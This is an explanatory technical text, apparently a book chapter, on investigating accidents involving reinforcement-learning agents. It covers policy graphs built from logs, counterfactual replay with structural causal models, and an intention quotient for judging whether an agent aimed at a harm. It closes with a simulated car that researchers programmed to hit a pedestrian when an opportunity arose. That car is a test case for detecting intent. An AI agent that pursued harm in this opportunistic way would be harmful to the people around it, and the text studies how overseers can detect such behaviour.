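Sometimes the manufacturer won't release the policy, and the investigator has only logs of the agent's behaviour. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) show in *Intention-aware policy graphs* how to build a map from these logs. The map, called a policy graph, is a network of simplified states joined by the actions and changes in the logs. The analyst first chooses a short list of facts to describe each state, such as what the agent is holding. A program then converts the logs into these descriptions and counts how often the agent took each action in each state, and which state followed. If the vacuum was in front of the stool 50 times and turned away 45 of those times, the graph gives turning away a probability of 0.9.

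The test case was *Overcooked*, a game in which two agents share a kitchen and must cook and deliver onion soup. The researchers built each graph from 1,500 games of up to 400 steps. They tried four descriptions of the game state. The shortest covered what the agent was holding, the condition of the pots and the next move towards each item. The other three added what the partner was holding, the direction to the partner, or both.

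The first measure of a graph's quality is its entropy, the average uncertainty, in bits, about what happens next. A state that always leads to the same action and the same result has an entropy of zero, and an even choice between two actions adds one bit. For an agent trained to work with a human-like partner in the simplest kitchen, going from the shortest description to the longest reduced the uncertainty about the agent's action from 1.46 to 1.31 bits. But it raised the uncertainty about the next state from 0.52 to 0.90 bits, because there were more states to end up in.

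A more practical check is to have a program pick each action with the probabilities in the graph, then compare its score with the original agent's. In a kitchen where two agents have to pass things over a counter, the original pair scored about 108. With the shortest description, the copy scored about 108 less, which means it delivered nothing. Adding what the partner was holding made no difference, but adding the direction in which the partner stood brought the copy level with the original. As with the missing rain sensor, the description lacked a necessary detail, and here the difference in scores revealed the omission.

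An equal score doesn't prove that a copy has the same policy as the original, though. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues warn that a copy that outscores the original may have captured different behaviour. Their graphs of an agent that acted at random also matched its score closely, but only because the agent scored so little.

Entropy can also mislead. In an example from the paper, an agent at a traffic light always goes up on green, always goes left on yellow and picks at random among the other three directions on red. Because green is rare, a graph that merges green with yellow has lower entropy than one that merges yellow with red, so it looks better even though it loses the only distinction that affects reward. If green comes up 5 per cent of the time and yellow 50 per cent, the merged state shows the agent going up one time in eleven, apparently at random, when it was following a fixed rule.

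The paper therefore adds two measures that depend on guesses about the agent's goals, such as delivering soup. The graph gives the probability that the agent will go on to achieve a goal from each state, and the analyst attributes that intention to the agent wherever the probability passes a chosen threshold. Interpretability is the share of time the agent has at least one such intention. Reliability is the probability that it then carries the intention out. With the threshold at 0.5, one agent scored 77 per cent for interpretability and 91 per cent for reliability. An agent in another kitchen mostly delivered soup but had an intention only about 15 per cent of the time. Raising the threshold makes the explanations more reliable but leaves more behaviour unexplained.

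The two measures have to be read together. The random agent had high reliability because, from a few states, almost any sequence of moves eventually fulfils some goal, but it was in those states less than 0.1 per cent of the time. Both measures are also calculated from the graph's probabilities, so a reliability of 91 per cent is a prediction about the agent, and testing it requires fresh runs.

### States that the records never visited

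A policy graph estimates the probability of an action in a given state by dividing the number of times the agent took that action there by the number of times it visited the state. If the agent never visited a state, the estimate is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, and further computation on the same logs cannot produce a value.

Borrowing the answer from the most similar state in the record assumes that the agent treats the two states alike, which may be the point in dispute. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suggest using similarity to make up for scarce data, with some loss of reliability. Suppose all the drone's logs come from dry days and someone asks what it would do at A1 in rain. The nearest match is A1 in the dry, where the arrow points up, but the real drone would have flown diagonally into the zone.

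Collecting more of the same logs may not help, because the agent's own choices affect which states the logs contain. If a vacuum keeps away from the stool, there is no data on what it would do beside the stool. Likewise, if the agent never drove forward on some tile, the graph cannot show what would happen if it did. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues accept that policy graphs cannot yet answer counterfactual questions, which require a causal model as well as statistics.

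States the agent rarely visited provide only slightly better evidence of its policy than states it never visited. If the vacuum faced the stool 30 times and turned away every time, its policy could still be to drive on 5% of the time. Such a policy would produce that record about 20% of the time.

This can fail when an explanation is most needed, as it did in one of the *Overcooked* runs. Late in the game, the agent stood next to the serving point holding soup, with an onion on the counter in front of it. It had never been in that state in the 1,500 recorded games. Instead of delivering the soup, it alternated between trying to interact with the onion and turning on the spot. The graph had no entry for the state, so it could not be used to explain the behaviour. An analyst with access to the policy could have queried it directly in that state. Accidents often happen in unusual situations,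 which are the ones most likely to be missing from the logs.

### Checks before using a map as evidence

To check that the map comes from the version of the policy that was running at the time, an analyst needs more than a file name. They can compare the file's hash with that of the copy on the machine, then feed the recorded states back into the policy. A deterministic policy should return the logged action every time. Even one mismatch means that the version, the inputs or the log is wrong, or that the policy is not deterministic. If the policy is stochastic, the logged actions should occur about as often as the map predicts.

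If the manufacturer has updated the agent since the accident, people may try to judge from clips whether the update matters. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), a study in which participants compared an agent before and after an update in a grid world, notes that it is hard to predict a policy's behaviour across situations by watching its runs. An analyst with both versions can instead query them on every state and plot the differences.

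The inputs used to draw the map must also match those the agent receives. The maze network received a coarse 64-by-64-pixel picture, with small mazes padded out by walls, while the researchers looked at a sharper picture without the padding. Feeding the network the sharper picture would have tested it on a kind of input it had never encountered. If an agent has a memory, the memory's contents are part of the input, so two visits to the same tile may count as different states.

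Where a policy is stochastic, the map should show the probability of each action. A map that shows only the most likely action makes a policy that chooses between two actions with probabilities of 51% and 49% look the same as one that always chooses the first. The analyst also needs to know how the agent turned probabilities into actions when it was running. Some agents sample from the probabilities, others always take the most likely action, and some add occasional random actions for exploration. The map should reflect whichever rule the agent used.

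States that could never occur need marking, because an alarming arrow in an impossible state is evidence of very little. To find them, the analyst starts from the possible starting states and follows every action to every state it could lead to. Any state this search doesn't reach is unreachable in the model. The search must include actions the agent doesn't prefer. The calm drone's policy never takes it to A2, but the drone could be there, and removing A2 would remove the counterfactual. A separate mark for states that appear in the record shows which arrows have been tested against real behaviour.

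Finally, the analyst should test any map that approximates the policy, such as a decision tree or a policy graph, on behaviour not used to build it. Mishra and colleagues skipped this step because their tree was built from every state, which is reasonable when the table is complete. A graph built from logs still needs the test, because logs can miss states. The analyst should hold back whole runs instead of scattered steps, because neighbouring steps in a run are so alike that the test would otherwise be too easy.

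Even then, a high average can hide the error that matters. Suppose it rains on one day in fifty and the air is calm. Fifty flights involve 149 choices, three on each dry flight and two on the wet one. A map that ignores rain gets 148 of them right, or more than 99 per cent. Its one error is the choice at A1 in the rain, when the drone turned into the no-fly zone. The agreement rate should therefore come with a separate figure for states like those in the accident, and the number of times the test runs visited them.

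## Reading the behaviour record against the policy

Once a policy map has passed these checks, an investigator can go through the behaviour record. For each move, they work out what the agent perceived, look up the action its policy selects in that situation, and compare that action with what the machine did and what happened next.

### Going through the record move by move

An agent may receive much less information than an investigator can reconstruct afterwards. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) describes a simulated team of fire crews, bulldozers and aircraft on a 64-by-64-cell map. Each agent receives a 21-by-21-cell window around it, a coarse summary of the whole fire and a few facts about itself, but not its teammates' positions. Suppose an aircraft tries to drop water right next to a ground crew, which the simulation's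 rules forbid. The aircraft's policy had no input that could show the crew was there, even though the aircraft seems to have disregarded the crew when the full map is examined.

The lookup therefore has to use the agent's own inputs, including any errors. If the vacuum's sensor registered clear floor where the stool stood, the state to look up is the one with clear floor.

The lookup gives the probability of each action in that state. The investigator then checks whether the machine carried out the action it chose, and how likely that action was to lead to the recorded result. The vacuum's record ran tile 14, tile 15, tile 22, pot on the floor. With a full log, it might look like this:

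| Move | Policy in that state | Chosen | Executed | Result | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From tile 14 | Always forward | Forward | Forward | Tile 15 | Chosen, with the expected result |
| From tile 15, on the rug | Always forward | Forward | Slid sideways | Tile 22 | Fault in execution |
| From tile 22, facing the stool | Turn away 0.9, drive on 0.1 | Drive on | Drove on | Pot on the floor | Rare draw of a stochastic policy |

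Under a different policy, the same recorded states could put the last move in a fourth class, where the agent takes its usual action and gets an unlikely result. Suppose the vacuum always brushes past the stool on its way to the dock, and a brush topples the stool one time in fifty.

These classes don't show whether the agent aimed at the harm. An expected result may be a side effect, and an unlikely one may be what the agent was aiming for, as with the assassin who fires from too far away. Even a fault in execution can be misleading, because a vacuum that trained on the rug may have learned to use its slips. If it crosses the rug beside the stool when a bare route is just as short, it may be sliding into the stool to get to the soil. The investigator can test this by changing the policy's input to show an empty pot and checking whether the vacuum still takes the rug route.

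Even an action that the policy rarely selects can appear many times in a long record. An agent that takes an action one time in a hundred will take it about 176 times in 17,600 actions, the length of the cybersecurity log that Hilbert mentions. Anyone who searches such a log for odd actions will find many, so it is better to decide what counts as rare, and which actions matter, before looking.

A harm can also depend on several moves. The slip put the vacuum in front of the stool and the rare draw sent it forward. If either had not happened, the pot would probably have survived. Tracing the harm is more complicated if someone else acts in between. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) covers such cases, for example when a clinician and an AI system treat the same patient. It divides the effect of one agent's action into the part that comes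 through the agents' later actions and the part that comes through changes in the patient.

### What the log has to contain

Most of the procedure depends on things that engineers have to record at the time.

| Item to log | What it allows |
|---|---|
| The agent's inputs, including the contents of any memory | Recovering the state as the agent perceived it |
| The version of the policy, and the rule that turns its probabilities into actions | Querying the right policy in the right way |
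| The chosen action | Separating the choice from its execution |
| The executed action, for example from wheel or motor readings | Finding faults in execution |
| The resulting state, and outside conditions such as wind | Judging how likely the result was |
| Random seeds, and the state of the random number generator | Repeating the agent's draws, or replaying a simulation |

Computers usually get their random numbers from a generator, a program that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long fixed sequence that looks random. An investigator who has the seed, the inputs and the policy the vacuum was using can repeat its draw at tile 22 and confirm that the result was "drive on". Without the seed, they can only run the policy many times and see how often it makes that choice. The seed can't reproduce the slip on the rug, because the generator didn't cause it.

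In a simulator, the accidents come from the generator too, so an investigator can replay everything. To return to a moment in a fire, Moghaddasi saves the state of the fire and the crews (including their water and timers), each agent's past inputs and actions, the program's internal records and the state of the generator. If a replay restores all of these and nobody changes an action, the rest of the fire unfolds as it did before.

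Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026) explain in *Realizing Common Random Numbers* why rerunning a simulation with an action changed is harder than repeating it exactly. An ordinary random number generator produces its numbers in order, so if the altered run uses one more number than the original did, every later event gets a different number. In their example, some people in a simulated epidemic receive a placebo vaccine, and the program still draws a number for each of them to check whether the vaccine worked. This shifts all the later draws, so people meet, fall ill and recover differently, and the placebo appears to have changed the epidemic. In a drone simulator, one extra draw for compass noise after a changed turn could alter the wind for the rest of the flight.

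Buffalo and colleagues recommend calculating each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "wind at 14:03", so that the same event gets the same number whatever happened before it. The placebo is also a good test of a simulator. The investigator adds a change that uses extra random numbers but should make no difference, then compares the two runs. If they differ, replays with changed actions are not valid. Matching runs don't rule out the same problem elsewhere in the simulator.

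### When the log leaves out the action

Many logs contain positions but not commands. Suppose a drone has a stochastic policy that steers up from A1 with probability 0.7 and diagonally with probability 0.3. The record shows that it went straight from A1 to B2, in the no-fly zone. In the gust model, the drone reaches B2 with probability 0.8 if it steers diagonally, and drifts there with probability 0.1 if it steers up.

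There are two ways to get the recorded move. The drone steers diagonally and goes where it steered with a probability of 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. It steers up and a gust carries it into the zone with a probability of 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. The probability that it chose the diagonal, given that it ended up in B2, is therefore

0.24 / (0.24 + 0.07) = 0.24 / 0.31 ≈ 0.77

In a hundred such flights, the drone would go from A1 to B2 about 31 times, and on about 24 of those it would have steered there. That might satisfy a civil court that decides on the balance of probabilities, but it would leave a lot of room for reasonable doubt in a criminal trial.

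The answer depends on the wind figures as well as the policy. If gusts were twice as common, the chosen move would succeed with probability 0.6, the other two would each happen with probability 0.2, and the result would fall to 0.18 / 0.32, or about 0.56. The rest of the flight path can't improve the estimate, because in an MDP what happens after the drone reaches B2 doesn't depend on how it got there. Better evidence has to come from another source, such as motor readings or a nearby weather station. If the station recorded still air at that minute, the drone must have steered diagonally.

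A deterministic policy needs no such calculation, but it can make an investigator overconfident. If the map's arrow at A1 points up, a gust is the only explanation the model allows for an entry into B2, however often it happens. But if the drone enters B2 on eight flights out of ten when the model predicts one in ten, that is good evidence that the map or the wind model is wrong.

### Replaying a move with a different action

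After a harm, people usually ask whether it would have happened if the agent had acted differently. A patient who sues for malpractice, for example, has to show that the injury would not have happened without the doctor's mistake.

Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, distinguish what-if questions from hindsight questions, which are easy to confuse. A hockey player who passed the puck might ask the what-if question, "What if I had taken a shot?" If the player adds, "I failed to score," it becomes a hindsight question, because the answer must now account for what happened. For the drone, the what-if question is how likely a drone that steers diagonally from A1 is to enter B2, and the gust model gives 0.8. The hindsight question is about a particular drone that steered up and still ended up in B2. Its flight is evidence about the wind at that moment,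 but the transition probabilities don't show how to use that evidence.

Even a what-if question can get a wrong answer if the log leaves out something the agent perceived. A player's health affects both whether they shoot and whether the shot goes in, so a coach who can't see injuries will misjudge how well shooting works. Investigators usually lack this kind of information too. If the drone steers diagonally only in rain, and rain brings gusts, logs that omit the weather will make diagonal steering look unreliable in all conditions.

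To answer a hindsight question, the investigator infers from the record which chance events occurred, changes the action, and replays the move with the same chance events. This requires a structural causal model, a set of equations in which the present state, the action and a chance term fully determine the next state. *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (2018) used such models to train agents on logged episodes by working out what would have happened under different actions.

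The difficulty is that an MDP doesn't determine which equations to use. Two different kinds of wind fit the gust model equally well.

In the first, the wind's direction doesn't depend on how the drone steers, as in Ashton's example. The air is still with probability 0.7, and the wind blows up, right or diagonally with probability 0.1 each. When the wind blows, the drone moves with it, whichever way it steers. A drone that steers up therefore goes up with probability 0.8, which is 0.7 for still air plus 0.1 for wind blowing up.

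In the second, a gust comes with probability 0.2 and replaces the chosen move with one of the other two, each equally likely. If the drone again steers up, it goes up with probability 0.8, and right or diagonally with probability 0.1 each.

The next question is whether the drone that steered up and landed in B2 would still have entered B2 on that move if it had steered diagonally.

| | Wind with its own direction | Gust that replaces the chosen move |
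|---|---|---|
| Inferred from the record | The wind blew diagonally | A gust knocked the drone off its chosen move |
| Replay with diagonal steering | The wind carries it diagonally, into B2 | The gust knocks it off the diagonal, to A2 or B1 |
| Probability of entering B2 | 1 | 0 |

More flight logs won't show which model is right, because each flight tries one command in one gust and both models predict the same frequencies for every command. An investigator could test the models by flying two drones side by side and steering them differently through the same gust. Wind with its own direction would push both drones the same way, while the other kind of gust would never send a drone along the path it was steered.

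Knowing how the machine works also helps. The first model is closer to real wind, but the second might suit a loose steering linkage, which makes the drone take a different action from the one it chose.

A simulator with perfect records doesn't avoid this problem. Suppose the program draws a number between 0 and 1 and assigns each square a part of that range equal in length to its probability. If it always lists the squares in the order A2, B1, B2, a number above 0.9 puts the drone in B2 whether it steers up or diagonally. If it first lists the square the drone steers toward, the same number puts a drone that steers diagonally in A2 or B1.

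*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) gives a similar example in which swapping two items on the program's list changes the counterfactual outcome. The replay's answer is exact for the program, but it applies to a real drone only if the program's gusts work the way real ones do.

### Choosing a causal model or bounding the answer

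Oberst and Sontag narrow the choice with an assumption they call counterfactual stability. In a replay, the outcome can switch from the recorded one to another only if the new action multiplies the other outcome's probability by a larger factor than the recorded outcome's. Steering diagonally instead of up makes B2 eight times as likely, leaves the probability of B1 unchanged and cuts that of A2 to an eighth. B2's probability rises by the largest factor, so the drone still ends up there with a probability of 1. This result is consistent with a wind that has its own direction and rules out a gust that replaces the chosen move. But it depends entirely on the assumption, which Oberst and Sontag acknowledge data can't test.

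They also propose the Gumbel-max model, which satisfies the assumption. Each possible outcome's score is the logarithm of its probability plus a random number drawn from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The outcome with the highest score happens. In a replay, the investigator keeps random numbers that fit the record and changes only the probabilities. The model works for any list of outcomes, which helps explain why many later researchers adopted it.

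Oberst and Sontag tested counterfactual replay on 1,000 simulated patients with sepsis. They trained a new treatment policy on records that left out blood glucose and diabetes. Standard methods rated the new policy above the one that had produced the records, although it was worse. The counterfactual replays overrated it just as much, but they identified particular records to check. In about 10 per cent of the records, the patient had died and the model predicted that the new policy would probably have saved them. In one of these, the new policy stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The model's state didn't include glucose, so it predicted a quick discharge. A doctor reading the chart could have caught the mistake, and an investigator should check replays against outside evidence in the same way.

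Another approach is to calculate the lowest and highest answers that any compatible causal model could give. In *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025) found formulas for these bounds that are simple enough to work out by hand. For the drone that steered up and landed in B2, the bounds without further assumptions are 0 and 1, so they don't narrow the answer.

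They are much more useful for the drone that steers diagonally and enters B2. Its operator might plead that a gust would have carried it in anyway. Call the probability of entering B2 when steering up *p*, which is 0.1, and the probability of the recorded result when steering diagonally *q*, which is 0.8. Then

highest probability = *p* / *q* = 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125

lowest probability = (*p* + *q* − 1) / *q*, or 0 if that is negative = 0

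The operator's excuse is possible but weak, because steering up would have kept the drone out of B2 on that move with a probability of at least 0.875 under either causal model. The probability that the drone would have entered B2 anyway is 0.125 if the wind has its own direction and zero if the gust replaces the chosen move.

The bounds are tight in this case because the recorded result was the likely one. When the drone steers up and lands in B2, the result is rare, and the transition probabilities give little information about what else would have happened during that event. Accidents are often rare events, so the bounds are likely to be wide when investigators study them. In tests by Lally and colleagues, the average gap between the bounds was 0.10 in a grid world with little randomness and 0.65 in a more random version.

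To narrow the gap, they add counterfactual stability and a second assumption, counterfactual monotonicity. Under monotonicity, seeing a result can't make it less likely in the replay, and a result that was possible but didn't happen can't become more likely. This doesn't hold for the drone. If the drone steered diagonally and went diagonally, the air was probably still. With a wind that has its own direction, steering up would then have taken the drone to A2 with a probability of 0.875 instead of the usual 0.8, an increase that monotonicity rules out.

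Lally and colleagues let the analyst drop either assumption where an expert finds that it doesn't fit. Dropping both widened the average gap only slightly in the less random grid world, from 0.08 to 0.10.

The calculations so far treat the transition probabilities as known, but in practice they must be estimated. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) extends the bounds to estimated probabilities. Suppose the data show only that a drone enters B2 between 5 and 15 per cent of the time when steering up, and at least 70 per cent of the time when steering diagonally. The operator's best case then rises from 0.125 to 0.15 / 0.7, or about 0.21.

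The amount of data needed can be large. In one grid world, the exact lower and upper bounds on the total reward from a better policy averaged 249 and 387. With a model learned from 10,000 runs, the bounds were still wider, averaging 183 and 398. An investigator of a real accident may have far fewer runs.

The 2026 paper also describes a search for the fewest changes of action that would have produced a good enough average result, even under the least favourable compatible model. This can help an investigator find the choices that mattered in a long record. In one run, the agent ended in a fire. Changing a single move avoided the fire in most replays, but none of those replays reached the goal. With two changes, more than 60 per cent of replays reached the goal. The choices that count as responsible for the accident therefore depend on whether the investigator compares it with a safe run or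 a successful one.

### Skill, luck and the no-fly zone

A run's return can be split into the value of the starting state, skill and luck, but even if most of the return came from luck, the outcome was not necessarily an accident. "Luck" here means luck in reward, and an agent's reward may have nothing to do with the harm.

The drone that goes round the zone shows how far apart the two can be. It steers up from A1, and the flight has a cost equal to the distance it covers. If it reaches A2 or B1, it has flown 1 and has 2.4 left to go, for a total of −3.4. If a gust carries it into B2, it has flown 1.4 and has 1.4 left, for a total of −2.8. The average over the gusts is

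0.9 × (−3.4) + 0.1 × (−2.8) = −3.34

The gust into the no-fly zone therefore counts as −2.8 − (−3.34) = 0.54 of good luck. A drone that stays out of the zone and reaches A2 as planned has 0.06 of bad luck.

These figures use Ashton's printed values, which leave out later gusts, but including those gusts only lowers the 0.54 to about 0.50. Pan and Schölkopf assume that the state and the action fix the reward for each move, whereas the drone's reward also depends on where the wind takes it. The 0.54 combines a gain of 0.90 from the better position and a loss of 0.36 from the longer first leg, both due to the gust.

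A drone that always steers diagonally from A1 in the same wind has a good-luck value of only 0.12 when it enters the zone, so the accidental entry counts as more than four times as lucky as the deliberate one. Neither drone gets any credit for skill, because both policies are deterministic.

On a nine-square grid, anyone can check these figures. In larger systems, they depend on a neural network's estimates of value, which may be good enough for training but still wrong about single actions. Moghaddasi tested four networks that predicted about 90 per cent of the variation in the fire team's return. Their estimates of what each action contributed, calculated in the same way as skill, were between 9 and 42 times larger than the effects measured by replaying the fire with different actions.

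The network can misjudge how actions compare, partly because a single action often changes the return by less than the error in the network's predictions. Training also never shows the network what the other actions would have led to at the same moment. Before relying on a skill figure, an investigator should therefore replay a sample of moments with different actions and compare the results with the network's predictions. This takes many runs, and for one of the networks even 256 replays of each action were too few to rank an agent's actions reliably.

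To separate choice from chance in a harm, it makes more sense to split the harm itself. A flight scores 1 if it enters the zone and 0 if it doesn't. The value of A1 is then the probability that the drone enters the zone during its flight. For the drone that goes round, this is 0.1 for the first move plus 0.9 × 0.1 for the second, or 0.19. For the drone that steers diagonally from A1 and goes round if a gust knocks it off course, it is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82.

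Luck accounts for the remaining 0.81 when a gust carries the first drone from A1 into B2, but only 0.18 when the second drone flies there as steered. Skill is still zero for both, so the difference in their choices appears only in their starting values, 0.19 and 0.82. An investigator could have calculated these values from the policy and the wind model before either drone took off.

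## Measuring how near the policy comes to aiming at the outcome

A 0.82 probability of entering the no-fly zone counts against the drone only if other policies would have entered less often in the same wind. In a storm that blew nearly everything into B2, even a careful drone might enter eight times in ten. Conversely, if the policy most likely to enter did so only one time in ten, a drone that entered one time in eleven would be doing almost all it could to get there. Cano Córdoba and colleagues therefore compare the agent's policy with the policies most and least likely to bring about the outcome. *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba's 2025 doctoral thesis, refines the method and answers some objections to it.

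### The lowest, highest and actual probability

The investigator first describes the outcome as a set of states, such as every state in which the drone is over B2. A state's reach probability is the probability that the agent, starting there, ever reaches that set. A program called a model checker computes it exactly from the MDP and the policy. The reach probability is 1 for states in the set and 0 for states from which the set can't be reached. For every other state, it is the average of the next states' reach probabilities, weighted by how likely the agent's action is to lead to each. To find the highest probability any policy could achieve, the model checker replaces the agent's action in each state with the one most likely to lead to the outcome. To find the lowest, it uses the action least likely to lead there.

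The gust model is small enough to do this by hand, starting next to the zone. At A2, a drone that steers right enters B2 with probability 0.8, and one that steers any other way drifts in with probability 0.1. The same holds at B1, where up is the way in. For A1, this gives

highest = 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.96

lowest = 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.19

A drone gets the highest figure by steering diagonally and turning back towards B2 whenever a gust knocks it off course. It gets the lowest by steering up or right and then keeping away from B2.

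The scope of agency is the gap between the two, here 0.96 − 0.19 = 0.77. A scope of 1 means that the agent could guarantee the outcome or rule it out, and a scope of 0 means that its choices made no difference. The intention quotient gives the position of the agent's own policy in this gap:

intention quotient = (actual − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

| Drone | Steers at A1 | Steers at A2 | Steers at B1 | Probability of entering B2 | Quotient at A1 |
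|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes round | Up | Diagonally | Diagonally | 0.19 | 0 |
| Takes the shortcut | Diagonally | Diagonally | Diagonally | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Takes a detour into the zone | Up | Right | Up | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Most likely to enter | Diagonally | Right | Up | 0.96 | 1 |

The shortcut drone's quotient is (0.82 − 0.19) / 0.77, which also happens to round to 0.82. The detour drone has the same arrow at A1 as the drone that goes round and, according to Ashton's printed values, the same value there. Their quotients still differ because the calculation also uses the arrows at A2 and B1, including any that the drone never followed that day.

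For an agent with perfect knowledge of its environment, Cano Córdoba and colleagues set a stricter test: only a policy that gives the outcome its highest possible probability shows evidence of intentional behaviour. The shortcut drone would fail this test because it stops heading for B2 once a gust has pushed it to A2. Cano Córdoba lists reasons why an agent that does aim at an outcome might still fall short of the maximum. Its training may have ended too early, or it may be trading the outcome off against other goals. The environment it trained in may also differ from the analyst's model, for example because the analyst has divided a continuous street into squares. A quotient allows for such shortfalls, but it needs a cut-off.

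The thesis also proves that swapping "reach" for "avoid" leaves the scope unchanged and changes the quotient from q to 1 − q. A score of 0 for reaching an outcome is therefore a score of 1 for avoiding it, which means that no admissible policy would have been less likely to reach it. The drone that goes round scores 1 for avoiding B2 although its reward didn't include the zone, so a high quotient alone doesn't prove a purpose.

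### Scoring a whole record

A record contains many states, and the agent may score differently in each. Cano Córdoba and colleagues average the quotients along the record, giving each state a weight equal to its scope. Multiplying this out gives a simpler form:

quotient of the record = sum of (actual − lowest) / sum of (highest − lowest)

Moments when the agent had a lot of control therefore count most, and those when it could change nothing don't count at all. In an invented example in the thesis, an agent stays close to the highest probability for most of the record and drops towards the lowest only in the final state. Cano Córdoba says this change comes too late to exonerate the agent.

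The verdict depends on one threshold for scope and two for the quotient. If the average scope along the record is below its threshold, there is not enough evidence either way. Otherwise, a quotient at or above the upper threshold counts as evidence of intentional behaviour, and one at or below the lower threshold counts as evidence of non-intentional behaviour. Anything in between is undecided. In the researchers' study, the scope threshold is 0.5 and the quotient thresholds are 0.25 and 0.75.

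These rules give no verdict on the shortcut drone's flight into the zone, even though the drone had a great deal of control at A1, the only state where it could still affect the outcome. The record consists of A1 and B2. At A1 the scope is 0.77. At B2 the drone has already entered the zone, so every policy has a reach probability of 1 and the scope is 0. B2 has no weight in the quotient, which stays at 0.82. But the scope for the whole record is a plain average over the two states, 0.77 / 2 = 0.385, which is below the 0.5 needed for a verdict.

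If a record ends in the outcome, its last state always has a scope of 0, so the average scope of a two-state record can reach 0.5 only if the agent had complete control in the first state. Even a small chance of a gust keeps the average below 0.5, which rules out a verdict.

Starting the record earlier also changes the result, even though the drone behaves the same way. Suppose the drone leaves its depot by a ramp that leads only to A1. It has no choice to make on the ramp, but the highest and lowest probabilities there are the same as at A1, so the scope is again 0.77. The average over the ramp, A1 and B2 is 1.54 / 3, or about 0.51, and the verdict becomes "intentional".

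The final state has less effect on the average in a long record, so the problem matters less for a car approaching a crossing over many steps. Still, the analyst would do better to average the scope only over states where the outcome was still undecided, and to decide in advance where the record starts. Reporting the scope at each decision, as well as the average, would also reveal the problem.

### Neighbourhoods and commitment

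Cano Córdoba extends both measures from records to any set of states, and suggests using a "ball", meaning all states within some distance of the outcome. This is useful for a car in a large city, because how it drives near a wall is better evidence of whether it aims at walls than how it drives on an empty road.

On the drone's grid, only A1, A2 and B1 carry any weight, with scopes of 0.77, 0.7 and 0.7. The shortcut drone scores 0.82 at A1 and 0 at the other two, which gives it 0.63 / 2.17, or 0.29, for the neighbourhood. The detour drone scores 0.82, 1 and 1, or 0.94 overall. At A1 the two were level, but after a gust one of them carries on round the zone and the other steers back in. An investigator who wants to know how firmly a policy pursues an outcome learns more from the neighbourhood than from the record. (The average scope over all nine squares is only 0.24, so the analyst would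 again have to leave out the squares where the drone can no longer enter.)

The thesis also defines an agent as committed to an outcome if, from some point in the record onwards, its quotient stays high whenever the outcome is still possible and not yet practically certain. So an agent can give up on a hopeless goal, or turn to something else once success is assured, and still count as committed. This follows a long tradition in the theory of rational agents, which treats an intention as a goal the agent keeps until it achieves it or believes it can't.

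In the formal version, "some point" can be the last state of the record. If the record ends in the outcome, the condition then holds trivially and every agent counts as committed. To fix this, the definition would have to require that the point come while the outcome was still undecided.

### Generating more scenarios

When a record is inconclusive, Cano Córdoba and colleagues create similar records, called counterfactual scenarios, and score the agent on those too. They add a fixed number of scenarios at a time, pool them with the original record and check the thresholds again, until they reach a verdict or a preset limit. They change the conditions in these scenarios and recalculate the probabilities, whereas replaying a single move keeps the original chance events.

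They propose three sources of scenarios. The first is an expert who asks, for example, what the car would have done if it had been driving more slowly or if the pedestrian had been visible earlier. This is close to what lawyers already do, but it takes a lot of the expert's time.

The second is automatic. The analyst sorts the variables that make up a state into those that characterise the sequence of events, such as the positions of the car and the pedestrian, and background conditions that stay fixed throughout, such as the amount of water on the road. The program keeps the first kind as recorded and varies the second within stated ranges. A new scenario qualifies only if every step in it is still possible and it still ends in the outcome. (The 2023 paper calls the variables to be changed "integral" and the others "peripheral", and the thesis swaps the names.)

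The third source requires only a measure of distance between states, with no sorting. The program looks for records whose states are all close to the original ones. If no natural distance exists, the analyst can use a bisimulation distance, which treats two states as close when the same actions lead to similar results with similar probabilities. This distance works for any MDP, but it takes a lot of computation, and the user may find it hard to see why two states count as similar.

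None of this would help with the two-state drone flight. The automatic method would vary the wind and keep the path A1, B2, so each scenario's average scope would be at most 0.5, and including the original flight would keep the pooled average below 0.5. The loop would run to its limit and report insufficient evidence.

### The car and the pedestrian

The test case for the method is a simulated accident. A car drives along a street about 60 metres long at up to 5 metres a second. Ahead are a crossing and a wet, slippery stretch where braking and accelerating may do nothing. The car can brake, accelerate or coast, and each action changes its speed by an uncertain amount. A parked truck hides a pedestrian, who moves up to a metre at each step and favours the crossing while trying not to be hit. The model has about 120,000 states and 400,000 transitions. In the record, the car hits the pedestrian.

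Along the whole record, the car under study came close to the highest possible probability of a collision, with a quotient of 0.73. The result was still inconclusive because the average scope was only 0.18. The road was slippery and the view was blocked, so even the best driver could have done little.

The program then generated scenarios in batches of five by varying where the slippery stretch began and ended, how slippery it was, how cautious the pedestrian was and whether the truck was there. The averages over five repetitions were:

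| Records in the pool | Quotient | Scope | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the original) | 0.73 | 0.18 | – |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 53 |
| 11 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 147 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 227 |
| 21 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 318 |

With 21 records, both figures met their thresholds, and the method found evidence that the car hit the pedestrian intentionally.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues then ran two other cars through the same accident. According to the thesis, they had programmed the original car to reach the end of the street and hit the pedestrian if an opportunity arose. They had designed the second car to ignore the pedestrian and the third to drive cautiously.

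| Car | Records used | Quotient | Scope | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Intentional |
| Reckless | 100 (the limit) | 0.53 | 0.64 | Undecided |
| Cautious | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Non-intentional |

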